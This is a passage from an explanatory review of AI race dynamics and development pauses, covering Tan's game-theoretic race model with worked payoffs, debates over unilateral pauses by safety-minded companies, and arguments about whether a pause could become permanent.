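Economists consider all three values plausible, so the choice between them matters more here than many disputes about the technology. Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because a longer life remains valuable even to someone who already has everything they want to buy. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore rests mainly on AI's medical benefits, not on economic growth.

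### Whether one developer can wait

A planner can wait and learn before deciding, but a developer with rivals may lose that option, because a rival can launch a dangerous system while the developer is still studying its own. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which a catastrophe would harm both competitors equally.

Suppose two developers are ready to deploy. If the first system deployed is safe, its developer gains 50 units and the other gains nothing. Deployment costs 10 units and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000 units.

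- Deploying first is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −65
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

Both results are terrible, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy does 35 units better by going first. The expected loss of 100 from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the results would be −965 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 35.

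In general, if the prize is *V*, the follower's share is *S*, the chance of safety is π and deployment costs *I*, going first is better when (1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*. This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. In the example, a developer would race for any prize above about 11 units, although deployment has a positive expected value for the developer only above about 122. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

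The result depends on the rival being about to deploy. If neither developer deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −65. A developer that trusted its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. Tan contrasts the race with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China.

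Tan also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to race. If it estimates its own chance of success at 95% and its rival's at 90%, its advantage from going first rises from 35 to 87.5. But if a developer's pause led its rival to take more care, raising the rival's chance of success to 95%, waiting would be worth −50, compared with −65 for going first. A developer deciding whether to pause therefore needs to know how its rivals would respond.

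Governments could also change the payoffs. In the example, giving the follower about 48% of the prize would stop developers from deploying before it was worthwhile for the two jointly. Tan also suggests making a developer deposit money that it would lose by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To deter this fully, the deposit would have to be twice the harm to one developer, or 2,000 units. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit a sum worth twice the harm of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

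### Stopping before others do

*Against SURA*, by the blogger Alexander (2026), argues against the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries must stop even if others continue. Alexander would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If governments fail to agree on one, Alexander thinks the leading safety-minded companies should pause together while they remain ahead of less careful rivals. They would use this time for alignment research with the most advanced AI available, then release their system just before those rivals caught up.

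On this view, a lead over competitors gives a company the option to wait, and a company that stops too soon wastes it. A two-month lead allows two months of research during a pause, and Alexander thinks this research would achieve more when AI is close to superintelligence. Bostrom also finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads last only a few months.

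However, a company has to keep advancing to stay ahead. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback in practice means building dangerous AI as fast as possible because the builders consider themselves the good side. According to Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander replied that a mutual pause remains the first choice, and accepted that safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves.

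Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a more limited plan, in which one company would stop its research into more capable models and invite others to do the same. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its rivals did not follow. If the attempt failed, the company would lose part of its lead but could still compete.

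This condition matters a great deal in the example with two developers. The leading developer pauses, and its rival stops too with probability *q*. If the rival stops, the leader's result improves from −65 to zero. If the rival continues and the leader never resumes, the leader's result worsens by 35, so pausing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 35%. If the leader does resume, and the delay creates only a 20% chance of losing the race, a failed pause worsens its result by 7 on average, and *q* needs to be only about 10%.

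Alexander would prefer companies to promise to pause if others do. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to obtain than a pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. A company that paused would face the same difficulty in deciding whether its pause had failed. It could reduce the ambiguity by announcing in advance how long it would wait and what evidence would count as a response.

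Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's point that people need a fallback in case a global pause fails, but expects that reasonable calls to stop will also help the fallback. Lifland recommends that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

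### Whether a pause could become permanent

A pause preserves the option to build superintelligence only if people can end the pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026) doubts that they could. Wolajacy attributes recent progress to heavy investment and improving chips, and argues that because investment depends on momentum, a pause would probably scare away investors, who would be hard to win back. Wolajacy concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance to build it.

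This argument supports a slow restart better than a permanent stop, because chips would continue to improve. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million after 25 years. Many universities could then afford it, even if large investors had lost interest.

Bostrom gives political reasons why a pause might last. The people in charge could always find a reason to wait a little longer. Competition would normally prevent this, but a strict worldwide ban would remove the competition. Bostrom also describes the opposite danger, in which chips and algorithms improve during the pause and AI advances abruptly when the pause ends.

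The AI researcher Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stop for very long, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Grace compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they never get warm again. Grace also argues that it would be odd to take huge risks now because we trust ourselves more than the people who would decide later.

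Later generations can reverse a restriction, but they may take a long time. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and a president ordered the ban's repeal only in 2025. Most people who were adults when the ban began had died by then. For someone who hopes that AI will extend their life, a pause of 50 years may be as bad as a permanent one.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can affect the decision to pause. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 20% now and would fall to 7% during a ten-year pause, in which about 8% of people would die. Someone alive today then has an 80% chance of surviving to benefit from superintelligence if developers launch it now, and 0.92 × 0.93, or 86%, if they wait. If the chance that the pause never ends is more than about 6.5%, waiting no longer improves that person's odds. Someone who also cares about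 future generations might accept a higher chance of a permanent pause, because humanity would survive it and might still flourish without superintelligence.

Governments could make a restart more likely by agreeing in advance on the safety evidence that would end the pause. Carlsmith expects this to be harder than agreeing to stop. Countries would have to continue safety research during the pause and jointly evaluate each proposed advance, which might require them to share the algorithms they most want to keep secret.
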